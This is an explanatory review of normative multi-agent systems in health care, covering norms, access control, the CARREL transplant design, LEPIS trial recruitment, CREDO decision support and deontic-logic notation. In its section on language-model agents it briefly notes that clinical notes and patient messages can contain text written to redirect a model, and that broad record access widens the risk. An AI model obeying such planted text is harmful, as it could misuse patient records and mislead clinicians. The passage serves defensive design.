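# Normative multi-agent systems in health care: uses, limits and open challenges

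## What is a normative multi-agent system, and why use one in health care?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that interact in a shared environment. Each agent perceives its surroundings and chooses actions towards goals without step-by-step instruction. A normative multi-agent system adds norms, which are explicit rules about what an agent must, may or must not do. Health care was an early field of application because hospitals work under many rules, which come from several authorities and change often.

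Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, list four properties that the classic literature expects of an agent: autonomy (it acts without direct intervention), reactivity (it responds in time to changes around it), pro-activeness (it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals) and social ability (it interacts with other agents or with people). Norms matter mostly because of autonomy, since a program that chooses its own actions may choose one that the hospital does not want.

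### One rule and its parts

Software can monitor compliance with a rule without controlling the people or programs the rule applies to. Javier Vázquez-Salceda's *Normative Agents in Health Care* (2004) illustrates this with a rule from organ transplantation that lets a nurse enter donor data in the register only if assigned to the transplant unit. All staff enter donor data through the same form. When a nurse submits it, the software can check whether the nurse belongs to the unit and send an alarm if not.

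"Nurse" here is a role, a position whose norms apply to whoever fills it. The rule would also apply to a software agent that did the nurse's data entry. When a nurse moves to another ward, only the assignment of people to roles changes.

The rule as worded is a permission. Obligations cover what an agent must do, and prohibitions what it must not do. A hospital might oblige the unit's nurses to enter a donor's data within an hour and forbid everyone else to write to the register. The prohibition matters because, as *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) points out, nobody can violate a permission. If the system's one norm is that transplant nurses may fill in the form, a cardiology nurse who fills it in has violated no norm. The word "only" in the English sentence implies a prohibition. Whoever writes the rule for a machine has to state that prohibition explicitly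 or set a default that forbids whatever no norm permits.

With the prohibition in place, the cardiology nurse's entry is a violation, an action or state that breaks a norm in force. The hospital can respond with a sanction, an adverse consequence for the violator, such as a report to the head of the unit. It can also carry out a repair, which returns the system to an acceptable state, for example by holding the entry until a transplant nurse has checked it. In transplantation the repair is usually more urgent, because punishing the nurse does not correct a wrong blood group in the register.

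The form could instead refuse the entry, and often that is the right choice. Making a violation impossible by blocking the action is called regimentation. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a railway platform whose gate opens only to a valid ticket. Regimentation works for prohibitions, such as stopping the cardiology nurse from entering data, but it cannot make the transplant nurse enter them on time. The book also objects to designs that assume illegal behaviour will not happen, because the designer then has no plan for when it does, and people do get past ticket barriers. Vázquez-Salceda adds that a violation can sometimes serve the system as a whole. We can imagine, for instance, a night when the only nurse on duty belongs to another ward and a donor's data cannot wait.

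An electronic institution is a software environment in which agents may interact only through defined roles, steps and norms. For the nurse rule, it would include the register and its form, the list of who belongs to which unit, the norms themselves, and a way to detect violations. Vázquez-Salceda wants the norms to be expressive enough, readable by agents and easy to maintain. Ease of maintenance is his main reason for keeping them out of program code. If developers write a rule into each agent's code, they have to repeat the design and verification of all that code whenever a new regulation arrives.

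### Where the field came from

The vocabulary for describing norms comes from philosophy and from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright broke a complete prescription into parts that programmers still use: who is to act, what they are to do, in what circumstances, and whether the action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden (the mood). In the nurse rule, the subject is the nurse, the action is entering donor data, the circumstance is assignment to the unit, and the mood is permission.

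Computer scientists began studying norms in the 1990s through work on artificial social systems. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces this line of work from the "social laws" of Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, which are constraints that a designer imposes in advance to stop agents from interfering with each other while leaving them otherwise free. Yoram Moses and Tennenholtz described the set of situations that all agents in a system can legally reach, and Vázquez-Salceda built his model on that idea. His agents can also leave the legal set, so his model needs to include violations and sanctions.

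Guido Boella and colleagues developed this agenda into a distinct field, normative multi-agent systems, between 2006 and 2008. Workshops followed, along with seminars in 2007, 2009 and 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The 2012 seminar brought together about forty invited specialists. In their seminar report, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the organisers Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2012) complain that many researchers were developing their own ad hoc concepts and applications because the field lacked a unified theory.

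The book of the following year also leaves the definition open, offering three. The first starts from social science and treats norms as restrictions on behaviour that agents pass on to each other. The second requires that agents can decide whether to follow explicit norms, and that the system fixes how far agents may change them. The third lists the mechanisms a system needs to represent, communicate, modify and enforce norms and to detect violations. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) quotes an older, looser definition by Andrew Jones and José Carmo, in which a system is a set of agents, "human or software", whose norms prescribe how they should and should not ideally behave. This perhaps fits a hospital best, because one set of norms covers both the nurse and the program that checks the form. Hospital rules also mostly come from an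 authority, so research on how customs emerge among agents matters less here than elsewhere in the field.

### Five problems of distributed care

In 2004, the European Union was planning a "European e-Health Area" in which patients could seek treatment in other member states and doctors there could access their records. The EU treaty left health care to the member states, so Vázquez-Salceda expected European, national and regional rules to continue to coexist.

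Organ transplantation was his test case, and a hard one. Donors are scarce. Tissues such as corneas or bone keep for days or years in a bank, but organs keep for hours, so the search for a recipient starts when a donor appears and has to run quickly across hospitals and sometimes across borders. Eurotransplant, one of the organisations that share organs internationally, then covered six countries. He lists five problems that any such distributed system faces:

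- Data exchange: each party collects different information and stores it in a different format.
- Communication: countries use different languages and terms for the same things.
- Coordination: distant teams have to work together, and organs, tissues and laboratory tests have to arrive safely.
- Varied regulation: the rules on exchanging organs are many, they sometimes conflict, and they change.
- Trust: in an open system nobody controls all the participants, and some may send false or partial data on purpose.

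Standard formats and agreed terms largely take care of data exchange and communication. Vázquez-Salceda considers coordination a borderline case. Conventional software may manage it, but medicine keeps producing unforeseen situations, which he counts in favour of agents. He argues that conventional software can hardly solve the problems of varied regulation and trust, and he bases the case for electronic institutions and explicit norms on these two problems. A journal version followed in *AI Communications* (Vázquez-Salceda, 2005).

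These are two arguments, and a hospital could accept either without the other. Coordination is a reason to use agents, while regulation and trust are reasons to make the rules explicit. Ordinary software could also check explicit rules.

The point about regulation is the stronger one. Vázquez-Salceda gives the good example of blood, which medicine classes as a tissue but Spanish law excludes from the tissue rules and regulates separately. If the hospital extends the nurse rule to tissue donors, whether it covers blood donors depends on whose definition of "tissue" applies. A program with a single built-in definition will be wrong in some contexts. Explicit norms, each with its own context and vocabulary, at least let the system represent both definitions. But his claim that such a system can "adapt automatically" to new regulations is overstated. Somebody still has to read the new law, write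 it as a norm and check it against the others, although they don't then have to reprogram every agent.

The argument about trust is weaker. A norm against false data helps only where false data can be detected. The form can check whether a nurse is on the staff list, but it can't check whether the blood group the nurse typed is correct. An electronic institution can still penalize false entries that are discovered.

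The report also contains no comparison with a conventional system. Vázquez-Salceda, who had already helped propose CARREL, an agent architecture for transplants, reviewed the earlier agent systems in the field and found that none of them dealt with norms. Those systems ranked recipients, planned transport routes or scheduled surgical teams. The review is evidence of a gap in the research, but it is not evidence that ordinary software would have failed.

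### What role-based access control already does

An obvious rival was role-based access control. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn, in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), had proposed that organisations grant permissions to roles instead of individual users. An administrator decides what each role may do and then assigns people to roles. Under the three rules given in *Role Based Access Control*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a user can carry out a transaction only with an active role, the user must be authorised for that role, and the role must allow the transaction.

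Role-based access control became a US national standard on 11 February 2004, according to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, and by 2010 most users in enterprises of 500 people or more worked under it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs used it for a large system in its hospitals, according to NIST's *Role Engineering and RBAC Standards*. The bibliography of Vázquez-Salceda's report, also from 2004, lists nothing on role-based access control.

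The nurse rule fits this scheme directly. The administrator creates a role called "transplant-unit nurse", lets it write to the donor register, and assigns it to the right people. The system refuses everyone else, so the hidden prohibition needs no separate rule. If the hospital later decides that transplant coordinators may also enter donor data, the administrator changes one setting and the code stays the same. For plain permissions, then, standard products already provided much of what Vázquez-Salceda wanted from explicit norms.

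Access is harder to control when the rule depends on a relationship, such as a rule that nurses may open only the records of patients in their care. NIST considers this objection using the example of a doctor who must be the patient's attending doctor. It replies that the 1992 model grants access "only if" the role requirement holds, which makes the role necessary but not sufficient, so designers can add further conditions. It does not specify how to add them, but newer designs do. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who requests an assigned patient's record. The policy allows the request if the login is verified and a treatment relationship exists, and it attaches a duty to log the access. If either condition fails and no other policy applies, the system refuses the request.

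But an access-control system makes a decision only when it receives a request. If the nurse who must enter donor data within the hour never opens the form, the system has nothing to evaluate, and the hour runs out without anyone noticing. A duty with a deadline therefore needs a system that can detect when the required action hasn't been taken.

Breaches cause similar trouble. Suppose the cardiology nurse borrows a colleague's login. The system treats the entry as proper, and when the breach is discovered, the role-based model doesn't specify whom to inform, which entry to hold, or whether to stop an organ assignment that relied on it. The model also doesn't record where its rules came from. A table of roles and permissions contains the administrator's reading of European, national and regional law, but doesn't show how the administrator resolved any conflicts between them.

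Access-control researchers saw part of this themselves. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu observed that access control had traditionally dealt only with authorization decisions, and they added obligations, conditions and controls that continue while the user has access. XACML, a standard language for access policies, also supports obligations, and allows an access only if the system correctly fulfils the obligations that come with it, according to *On Properties of Policy-Based Specifications* (2015). But *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the policy languages Rego and Cedar have no construct for obligations. The paper proposes one, with the example of an agent that may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the chief security officer. That duty still arises from a permission, whereas the nurse's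 duty to enter donor data arises because there is a donor.

Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh's *Desen* separates a technical tier, which determines what the software allows, from a social tier of norms, which describes what the parties expect of each other. Role-based access control belongs to the technical tier, and a hospital needs little else to implement the basic nurse rule. Norms become useful when rules also involve duties, deadlines and responses to breach.

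### From hand-programmed agents to language models

In 2004, programmers wrote an agent's beliefs, goals and plans by hand. A programmer could make such an agent follow the nurse rule by adding a check at the point where it settles on an intention, and anyone reading the code could find that check. Many of today's agents instead run on large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such agents in health care transcribe consultations, summarize records, draft notes and discharge instructions, and look up guidelines.

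People used to have to translate each norm from ordinary language into logic by hand, but a language model can work from the plain wording, as *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) notes. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) puts the norms into each agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model. A hospital could copy the nurse rule into the prompt word for word from its handbook.

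An agent given a rule may not keep to it. Bădică and colleagues contrast language models with older knowledge-based systems, which a developer could "tell" a new rule. The system stored the rule, and the developer could trace its effect step by step. Language models have no equivalent, because a rule in the prompt lasts only for the current query or session and retraining is costly. The same prompt may also produce different responses, so an agent that rejected the cardiology nurse's entry in the morning might accept it in the afternoon.

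Agents seem to handle unwritten norms even worse. In *Reading the Room*, Liu and Nalisnick (2026) placed language-model agents in a debating community with invented norms, so the models could not rely on norms they had seen in training. The baseline agents failed to learn the norms, even though doing so would have made their answers more accurate. Adding components to work out the norms gave results that varied a lot with the style of norm and the model behind the component, and the agents copied other members' pointless habits as well as the rules the community enforced. This suggests that a hospital should not expect agents to absorb the customs of a ward, though it does not show that an agent would ignore the nurse rule, since picking up norms by watching is harder than obeying a rule in the prompt.

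Language models also bring a hazard that hand-programmed agents mostly did not have, because they take instructions in the same form as data. *AI Agent Systems* warns that clinical notes, scanned documents and patient messages can contain text written to redirect the model. Broad access to records makes this more serious. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), connections to electronic health records typically grant such access, even though an agent summarizing one patient's cardiology history needs only the relevant part of that patient's record. An agent given the same role as the clinician it assists would have far more access than the task requires.

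Half of the 2004 design still works fairly well after this change. Vázquez-Salceda already assumed that an institution can neither see nor control the internal workings of the agents that join it. Checking actions at the form and responding to breaches works the same way whether the agent is a person, a hand-written program or a language model. The other half put norms into the agent's own reasoning cycle, so it depended on programmers being able to edit that cycle.

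Recent hospital designs rely on external checks. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) proposes a separate "policy auditor" agent that verifies each action against the rules of the jurisdiction and the institution. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a platform that would look up the applicable rules before its agents act, such as the EU's AI Act, the US health-privacy law HIPAA and India's data-protection law. Vázquez-Salceda's report discussed varied regulation as a European problem, but a hospital platform may now have to deal with it on three continents.

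## Which clinical systems have been built on norms, and were they used?

The most detailed electronic institution designed for medicine is CARREL, which researchers at the Technical University of Catalonia developed to allocate organs and tissues for transplant. As far as the published record shows, it never got beyond a formal design and some prototype software. Two other projects reached clinics, ePCRN-IDEA, which finds patients for clinical trials, and CREDO, which advises breast cancer teams, but both made little use of explicit norms.

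### CARREL: joining the institution

CARREL's designers started from Spanish practice, in which hospitals have a transplant coordinator and intermediary organisations, the OCATT in Catalonia and the ONT for the whole of Spain, connect the hospitals. They intended CARREL to automate much of the intermediaries' work. *Formalizing an electronic institution for the distribution of human tissues* (Vazquez-Salceda, Padget and colleagues, 2003) specifies the system for tissues, and *The organ allocation process* (Vazquez-Salceda, Cortes and colleagues, 2003) extends it to organs. Both papers use ISLANDER, a language for describing electronic institutions. An ISLANDER specification lists the institution's "rooms", the roles that may enter each room, and the messages that agents may exchange there. Developers can generate the skeleton of the program from the specification.

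A hospital that joins accepts norms on behalf of its agents. Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues, in *Extending CARREL's Architecture for Agents to Argue over the Viability*, give three of them:

- The hospital makes all organ offers and tissue requests through CARREL.
- It accepts the outcome of the assignment process.
- It reports any relevant event involving the organs and tissues it receives.

Inside the rooms, CARREL relies mostly on regimentation, meaning that an agent can send only the messages the protocol allows at that step. The joining norms are harder to guarantee. A coordinator could still arrange a tissue transfer privately with a colleague elsewhere, or never report that a graft failed, and no message protocol can prevent either. CARREL also has an "institution manager", an agent that logs every event and intervenes only when the system is heading for an unsafe state, such as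 a breach of the Spanish allocation rules.

### A request for a cornea

Suppose a surgeon needs a cornea. Cortés, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, in *UCTx*, describe the software on the hospital's side. The surgeon enters the patient's details and some preferences, for instance a young donor, a minimum density of cells in the cornea, or the hospital's own tissue bank. The software checks that the request is complete. It then creates a "finder" agent and gives it a sealed electronic envelope containing the patient's data, the urgency, the surgeon's preferences and the coordinator's electronic signature. The finder takes the envelope to CARREL, where it passes through three rooms:

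1. In the reception room the finder presents the hospital's electronic certificate. The room's manager, also an agent, turns away anyone from an unauthorised organisation and checks that the request is well formed.
2. In the tissue exchange room the manager lists the available corneas that meet the requirements. The finder weights each one according to the surgeon's preferences, and the manager makes a provisional assignment, which also settles cases where two finders want the same cornea. If nothing suits, the finder leaves and gives a reason, which CARREL logs for the authorities to inspect.
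3. In the confirmation room the finder accepts or refuses the cornea. If it accepts, the manager waits for a set time in case a more urgent request arrives. If none does, the manager confirms the assignment and supplies a delivery plan. Otherwise it withdraws the cornea, and the finder may go back and ask for another.

The hospital complies with the third joining norm when another of its agents later visits the consultation room to report that the cornea arrived, how the operation went and how the patient is doing.

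Because organs keep only for hours, the donor's hospital starts the search and looks for a patient, whereas with tissues the patient's hospital starts it and looks through a stock. The donor hospital's finder brings CARREL an offer with the donor's data, and CARREL searches the waiting lists and calls in agents from the hospitals with suitable patients. The manager of the organ exchange room asks these agents one at a time, in order of priority, until one accepts. If none accepts, the finder can take the offer to another CARREL platform. The designers hoped to link several platforms into a European service.

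The confirmation room also handles tissues and organs differently. A hospital that loses a cornea to a more urgent patient can ask for another, but a hospital that loses an organ leaves without one because organs are not kept in stock.

### Arguing over whether an organ is viable

Before anyone can allocate an organ, someone has to judge whether it is fit to transplant. In Catalonia the coordinator at the donor's hospital made that judgment, sometimes after consulting a transplant unit in the same building. If the coordinator considered an organ non-viable, other units never heard of it. Tolchinsky and colleagues cite OCATT figures from that time, the mid-2000s, for the share of organs discarded from detected donors:

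| Organ | Discarded |
|---|---|
| Liver | 15–20% |
| Kidney | 20% |
| Heart | 60% |
| Lung | 85% |
| Pancreas | 95% |

Their extension would let the transplant units dispute the coordinator's judgment. They argue that physicians apply different criteria and that an organ's viability usually depends heavily on who receives it. An organ from a donor with hepatitis C, for example, might be unsuitable for most patients but acceptable for one who already has the virus.

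In the extended design, the coordinator offers every organ, including those judged non-viable, and attaches the arguments for that judgment. CARREL calls in agents for the potential recipients, each with arguments about its own patient. In a new evaluation room, a manager agent weighs the arguments and labels the organ viable or non-viable separately for each patient. It gives a reason when it rejects an argument, and the debate has a time limit because the organ is deteriorating. The organ then goes into the ordinary exchange, but only for the patients it was labeled viable for. A unit may also argue that an organ the coordinator approved is unsuitable for its patient.

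The outcome depends on how the manager weighs the arguments, and Tolchinsky and colleagues were still designing the two components it would use to do this: a knowledge base of accepted medical criteria and a component that compares the arguments with past cases. We also can't infer from the discard rates how many organs the extension would save. Some discarded hearts and lungs would have been useless to every patient on the list, and the report does not estimate how many would have suited at least one.

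It is hard to establish how much of CARREL ever ran. Cortés and colleagues built the hospital's side with JADE, a Java toolkit for agents, following the protocols of the Hospital de la Santa Creu i Sant Pau in Barcelona. Two of the hospital's clinicians were co-authors, and the team expected the connection with CARREL to become fully operational. But *Towards a canonical framework for designing agents to support healthcare organisations* (Fox, Glasspool and colleagues, 2006) still describes CARREL as under development and as a test-bed for research on argumentation. None of these papers reports that CARREL allocated an organ or tissue to a real patient, and there is no known record of clinical use.

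### ePCRN-IDEA: finding patients for trials

Clinical trials often struggle to find enough eligible patients, who may be scattered across hundreds of general practices. ePCRN-IDEA looks for them during consultations. A researcher registers a trial with a central service at King's College London, and a national research database with over 12 million patient records supplies a list of people who might qualify. A program called LEPIS on the GP's computer monitors the record of the patient being seen. If the patient matches a trial, LEPIS alerts the GP, who can enrol the patient through the trial's website during the consultation.

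Garcia, Tyson and colleagues modelled this system in *An Analysis of Agent-Oriented Engineering of e-Health Systems* using ROMAS, a method that describes software in terms of agents, roles, organisations, norms and contracts. They defined six roles, including the GP, the researcher and the LEPIS manager, which LEPIS agents play. A human must fill the role that controls the information in the central service. Government rules on privacy and trials bind everyone, and each clinic or institute adds its own rules.

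A contract template sets out the duties and permissions of every LEPIS agent. When a patient's record changes, the agent must check the record against the trials. It may read the record, and it must pass on the patient's answer once the GP has entered it. The template recommends that the agent update its list of trials daily, but a clinic can negotiate a different interval. A clinic could write its own LEPIS, for example one that doesn't interrupt GPs at busy times, as long as the agent kept to the contract.

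Each norm in the template has fields for an expiry, a sanction and a reward, but all of them are blank. The template therefore requires an agent to check the record but sets no deadline and no consequence for failing to do so. The example shows how to write duties down but little about how to enforce them, although designers could fill in the fields later.

Garcia and colleagues liked the method overall but found two weaknesses. First, medical experts easily understood the ideas of agents, organisations and norms, but the vocabulary was confusing. Calling a patient an "agent" obscures who is meant, and medics call the clinic that recruits patients a "site", which they distinguish from the "organisation" that employs the researcher. Second, the method doesn't supply unwritten good practice. For instance, a GP might know not to mention a trial to a patient who has just had bad news, even though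 no regulation forbids it. Designers can add such practices as norms, but they have to do so again for each system and can easily leave something out. Garcia and colleagues suggested building these practices into a method made specifically for health care.

The ROMAS model describes retrospectively how an existing system could have been developed, so the later history of ePCRN-IDEA is evidence about LEPIS, not about norms.

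The first version of the system was being deployed in the UK in 2012, according to a paper by Feyisetan, Tyson and colleagues in *VII Workshop on Agents Applied in Health Care, A2HC 2012* (edited by Moreno, Cortés and colleagues, 2012). It was too slow to check large numbers of trials during a consultation, which lasts about ten minutes. A typical practice computer needed up to 100 milliseconds to check one patient against one trial, so checking 100,000 trials could take over two hours. A second version, a prototype, learned which conditions were common at each clinic and kept only the 100 most promising trials. In simulations of trials that each recruited for a single diagnosis, it produced about 71% of the alerts that a complete list would have given.

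LEPIS was then used in real trials. *The opportunities and challenges of pragmatic point-of-care randomised trials* (van Staa, Dyson and colleagues, 2014) reports on two of them. eLung compared immediate antibiotics with delayed or no antibiotics for flare-ups of chronic lung disease, and relied on alerts during unscheduled visits. It recruited 31 of a planned 150 patients. Retropro, which compared two statins, reached its target with 301. The software does not seem to have been the obstacle to recruitment. Several GPs who recruited patients said the process took five minutes and was straightforward, although recruiting during a routine consultation was the most controversial part of the design.

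LEPIS also became available in a commercial product, the Vision record system used by GPs. Cegedim Healthcare's help page *LEPIS Clinical Trial Flagging* lists it as third-party software for identifying patients eligible for studies, but gives no figures for how many practices used it.

### PROforma and CREDO: the software advises

John Fox's group in Britain began with medical decisions instead of institutions. Their language, PROforma, describes clinical guidelines as decisions, actions and plans that a computer can carry out. For each decision, the software lists the options, assembles arguments for and against each one, and compares them. For example, a strong family history of breast cancer would be an argument for referring a woman to a genetics clinic. The software can show the clinician these arguments, which a score alone would not provide.

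CREDO applies this approach to breast cancer. In 2006 Fox and colleagues planned it as a network of agents, each supporting one service such as radiology, surgery or palliative care. They counted around 65 significant decision points between detection and follow-up, and thought this kind of argument suited all of them.

A more modest version reached patients. Fox and Khan report in *From decision support systems to autonomous agents* that by 2014 the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London had used a CREDO system routinely for about four years. At the team's meetings, one screen showed the system's advice next to the scans. The system helped the team record data, assess risk, choose tests and treatments, and spot patients who qualified for trials. Clinicians could see the reasons for the advice and overrule it, and they remained responsible for every decision. Fox and Khan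 call the effect on compliance with guidelines "very promising", though they are describing their own technology.

CREDO is the clearest case of routine hospital use among the three projects, but it is doubtful whether it counts as a normative system. It recommends treatments and gives arguments for them, but it does not oblige the team to follow them. Choosing another treatment is therefore not a violation, and the system has no sanction or repair to apply. CREDO's use does suggest that clinicians will work with explicit, readable rules when the software leaves the decision to them.

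Fox and Khan warn that little more than a "flick of a switch" would let a PROforma system carry out its decisions without supervision, and that the cost of specialists' time would create pressure to allow this. They want such a system to explain its decisions, respect the user's preferences and let the user change its goals. An earlier PROforma system, the symptom checker on the NHS Choices website, could have displayed the reasons for its recommendation, but its designers showed people only the recommendation.

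### How many systems reached clinics?

Nobody seems to have a good count of the clinical systems built on norms, or of how many were used. The 2010 review *Agents applied in health care* examined 15 agent systems from the literature of 2002 to 2008 and found most were prototypes, which were not widely deployed and were hard to extend to other fields. In *A Survey on Agents Applications in Healthcare*, Sulis, Mariani and Montagna searched the literature from 2015 to mid-2022, found 2,941 papers and read 152 closely. They think agents suit health care well, but admit they cannot demonstrate a move from research to real systems.

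The second result is weaker evidence of non-use than it looks, because Sulis and colleagues kept only papers from top-ranked journals and conferences, where a hospital's IT department is unlikely to publish. Their survey could therefore miss a working system. However, both reviews cover agents of every kind, including many with no norms, so fewer norm-based systems must be in use than agent systems overall.

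The evidence for newer agents has a similar gap. According to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, real-world deployment was limited, and researchers mostly evaluated the agents in simulations or laboratories and rarely measured clinical outcomes or safety.

### Why so few?

In their survey, Sulis and colleagues attribute the slow uptake to health professionals' doubts about algorithmic errors, opaque reasoning, unclear regulation and machines that might equal or outperform them. This is plausible, but it is their own explanation and they did not test it.

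Liability may also have limited the use of these systems. It is hardly an issue in CREDO, because the clinicians decide. In CARREL's extension, however, if the evaluation agent labels a heart viable against the coordinator's advice and the patient dies, it is unclear who is responsible for the label. Still, none of these projects reports that liability stopped it, and newer health-care agents already work under existing law.

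The evidence about approvals is much better. In van Staa and colleagues' project, the governance process took over three years. Of 459 practices, 270 expressed interest, but only 31 gained approval for eLung and six recruited anyone. Retropro enrolled 20.6% of the patients starting a statin in the practices that recruited, but only 1.1% of those in the whole database. So the system found patients where practices took part, but most patients starting a statin were in practices that did not recruit. Root (2014), in *U.K. NIHR Publishes Point-Of-Care Trial Recruitment Study*, quotes van Staa as saying that "paperwork is the biggest stumbling block". These approvals were for medical research, though, and a hospital that buys software for ordinary care faces different ones.

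Formalisation takes a lot of work. CARREL's specification numbers its messages up to 45, and many have variants for different roles. Each message needs a sender, a receiver and defined content, and a change in the law could affect any of them. Fox and Khan add that clinical settings differ so much, and standards are so scarce, that most products end up as "one-offs". Their remedy was a shared repository of reusable guideline modules, which held about 50 examples in 2014. But the Royal Free system also needed a good deal of formal medical knowledge and was used for years, so the work of formalisation alone doesn't explain why CARREL wasn't used.

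Integration explains more of the difference. CREDO could be useful to a single hospital team. LEPIS had to read each practice's records and use the same medical codes, but one practice could install it without waiting for others to do so. CARREL needed current waiting lists from the hospitals and stock lists from the tissue banks, and its first norm required members to send every request through it. It would have been nearly useless with only two or three members, so a hospital had little reason to join first.

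Conventional arrangements may also have been good enough. The OCATT and ONT already matched organs to patients, and Tolchinsky and colleagues themselves call Catalonia a world leader in transplantation. LEPIS worked in practices without the ROMAS model. Even CARREL controls queries to its database with ordinary role-based access control. Norms might still have helped, especially in disputes over viability, which the existing process left to one coordinator. A useful test would have been to run CARREL alongside the OCATT on the same organ offers and compare the allocations and the time taken, but the published work on CARREL contains no such comparison.

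## How is a clinical rule written so that software can apply it?

Vázquez-Salceda's report includes, as an example, a rule that the allocator must assign a heart to a recipient within six hours of its extraction. A transplant coordinator knows how to apply this rule and that it is not meant for diseased hearts. Before a program can apply it, someone has to specify whom the rule binds, what they must do, when the duty begins and ends, which exceptions apply, and what data will count as proof. Three notations from the literature can each express most of the rule, but none can express all of it.

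### The heart rule, piece by piece

Vázquez-Salceda's language has three keywords for the kind of norm (OBLIGED, PERMITTED and FORBIDDEN), one for conditions (IF) and two for time (BEFORE and AFTER). The heart rule binds a role, the allocator, and the action is assigning the heart:

```
OBLIGED(allocator DO assign(heart, recipient))
```

An obligation to assign hearts needs a condition or deadline before the language accepts it. Without either, the obligation would be active at all times, and the allocator would have to keep assigning hearts. A prohibition can apply at all times, so `FORBIDDEN(person DO sell(organ))` needs no condition or deadline.

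The heart rule therefore needs its deadline. Some deadlines are a fixed date and time, but here the software has to compute one from an event:

```
OBLIGED((allocator DO assign(heart, recipient))
  BEFORE (time(done(extraction(heart, donor))) + 6hours))
```

Not every notation can express every clinical rule. In *How to Formalize Different Types of Norms in Multi-agent Systems*, Roshankish and Fornara (2024) point out that a notation may handle fixed deadlines but not one that the software must calculate when the norm takes effect. They also note that the field has no accepted list of norm types, which makes it hard to tell from a paper which rules its notation can cover. ODRL, a policy language recommended by the World Wide Web Consortium, has no formal semantics, so software can't automatically check compliance with policies written in it.

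The remaining piece is the enforcer. The keyword ENFORCE puts one norm inside another and makes a second party responsible for it. Vázquez-Salceda's own example obliges Spain's ONT to enforce the ban on selling organs. The same construction works for the heart rule:

```
OBLIGED(ONT ENFORCE(
  OBLIGED((allocator DO assign(heart, recipient))
    BEFORE (time(done(extraction(heart, donor))) + 6hours))))
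```

How the ONT finds out about a late heart, and what it does then, goes into a separate record attached to the norm.

The formula still omits things that a coordinator would take for granted. If the heart suits nobody on the waiting list, the allocator breaks the rule even though compliance was impossible. An exception for that case would need an IF condition, but the forms Vázquez-Salceda lists attach either a condition or a deadline to a norm, and this rule needs both. The deadline also covers only the assignment, so an allocator who picks a recipient after five hours and fifty-nine minutes has complied, even if the heart can no longer survive the journey.

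### Deontic logic and two of its difficulties

The three keywords come from deontic logic. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) gives the standard version, which adds three operators to ordinary logic. O(φ) means that φ is obligatory, P(φ) that it is permitted and F(φ) that it is forbidden. Forbidding something is the same as making its absence obligatory, so F(φ) ≡ O(¬φ). Under the axiom O(φ) → P(φ), whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

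Under this axiom, an allocator who must assign a heart is also permitted to assign it, so nobody can be both obliged and forbidden to do the same thing. If one hospital rule requires someone to do something and another forbids it, the logic treats the rules as a contradiction rather than a conflict that someone has to settle.

Duties that arise only after another duty is broken cause trouble here. Let *a* stand for "the allocator assigns the heart in time" and *r* for "the allocator files a lateness report", and suppose a hospital holds the following:

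1. The allocator must assign the heart in time: O(a).
2. It must be that, if the allocator assigns the heart in time, it files no lateness report: O(a → ¬r).
3. If the allocator doesn't assign the heart in time, it must file a report: ¬a → O(r).
4. The allocator did not assign the heart in time: ¬a.

Hospital staff would understand these statements without difficulty, but in standard deontic logic, statements 1 and 2 imply O(¬r), while statements 3 and 4 imply O(r). The report is then both forbidden and obligatory, which the axiom rules out. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a program could derive any duty, including a duty to discard every heart in the hospital. Rewriting statement 3 as O(¬a → r) removes the contradiction, but statement 1 already implies both this formula and O(¬a → ¬r). The rewritten statement therefore doesn't determine what the allocator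 should do when late.

This is Chisholm's paradox, named after the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. It matters in medicine because many clinical rules cover what to do after something goes wrong, such as a missed test or a wrong dose.

Exceptions are also hard to express in ordinary logic, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that nobody may assign a diseased heart. When a diseased heart arrives, the duty to assign it and the duty not to assign it both stand. The hospital could add "and the heart is not diseased" to the original rule, but it would then have to rewrite that rule for every new exception, and the program would have to rule out every exception before concluding that anyone has a duty.

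The established response, according to Kaewsawee and colleagues, is defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds by default until another rule defeats it.

### Who owes the duty to whom

Standard deontic logic has no place for the person to whom a duty is owed. Munindar Singh's notation adds one. A norm has the form n(subject, object, antecedent, consequent), where the subject and object are the two parties, the antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the norm is about. The letter *n* becomes *c* for a commitment, *p* for a prohibition or *a* for an authorization. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017), in *KONT*, write a physician's duty to operate in an emergency as c(physician, hospital, emergency, operate). The heart rule becomes:

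```
c(allocator, ONT, extracted, assigned_within_6h)
```

The allocator is now accountable to the ONT specifically, but the deadline appears only in the consequent's name. Kafalı and colleagues leave time out of their model and assume that a condition stays true once it becomes true. If the consequent were simply "assigned", an assignment after nine hours would satisfy the commitment. Other software has to measure the six hours and report the result.

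Authorizations are where this notation helps most. If the allocator merely has permission to read the donor's record and the hospital's server refuses access, the hospital has broken no norm, since nobody can violate a plain permission. An authorization is different:

```
a(allocator, hospital, extracted, read_donor_record)
```

Once the heart has been removed, the hospital must not block the allocator from reading the record. If it does, it violates the authorization and is accountable to the allocator. Kafalı and colleagues describe such an authorization as, in effect, a prohibition on the party that grants it. The allocator can hardly choose a recipient without the donor's data, so if the rule were only a permission, the allocator could be blamed for a delay the hospital caused.

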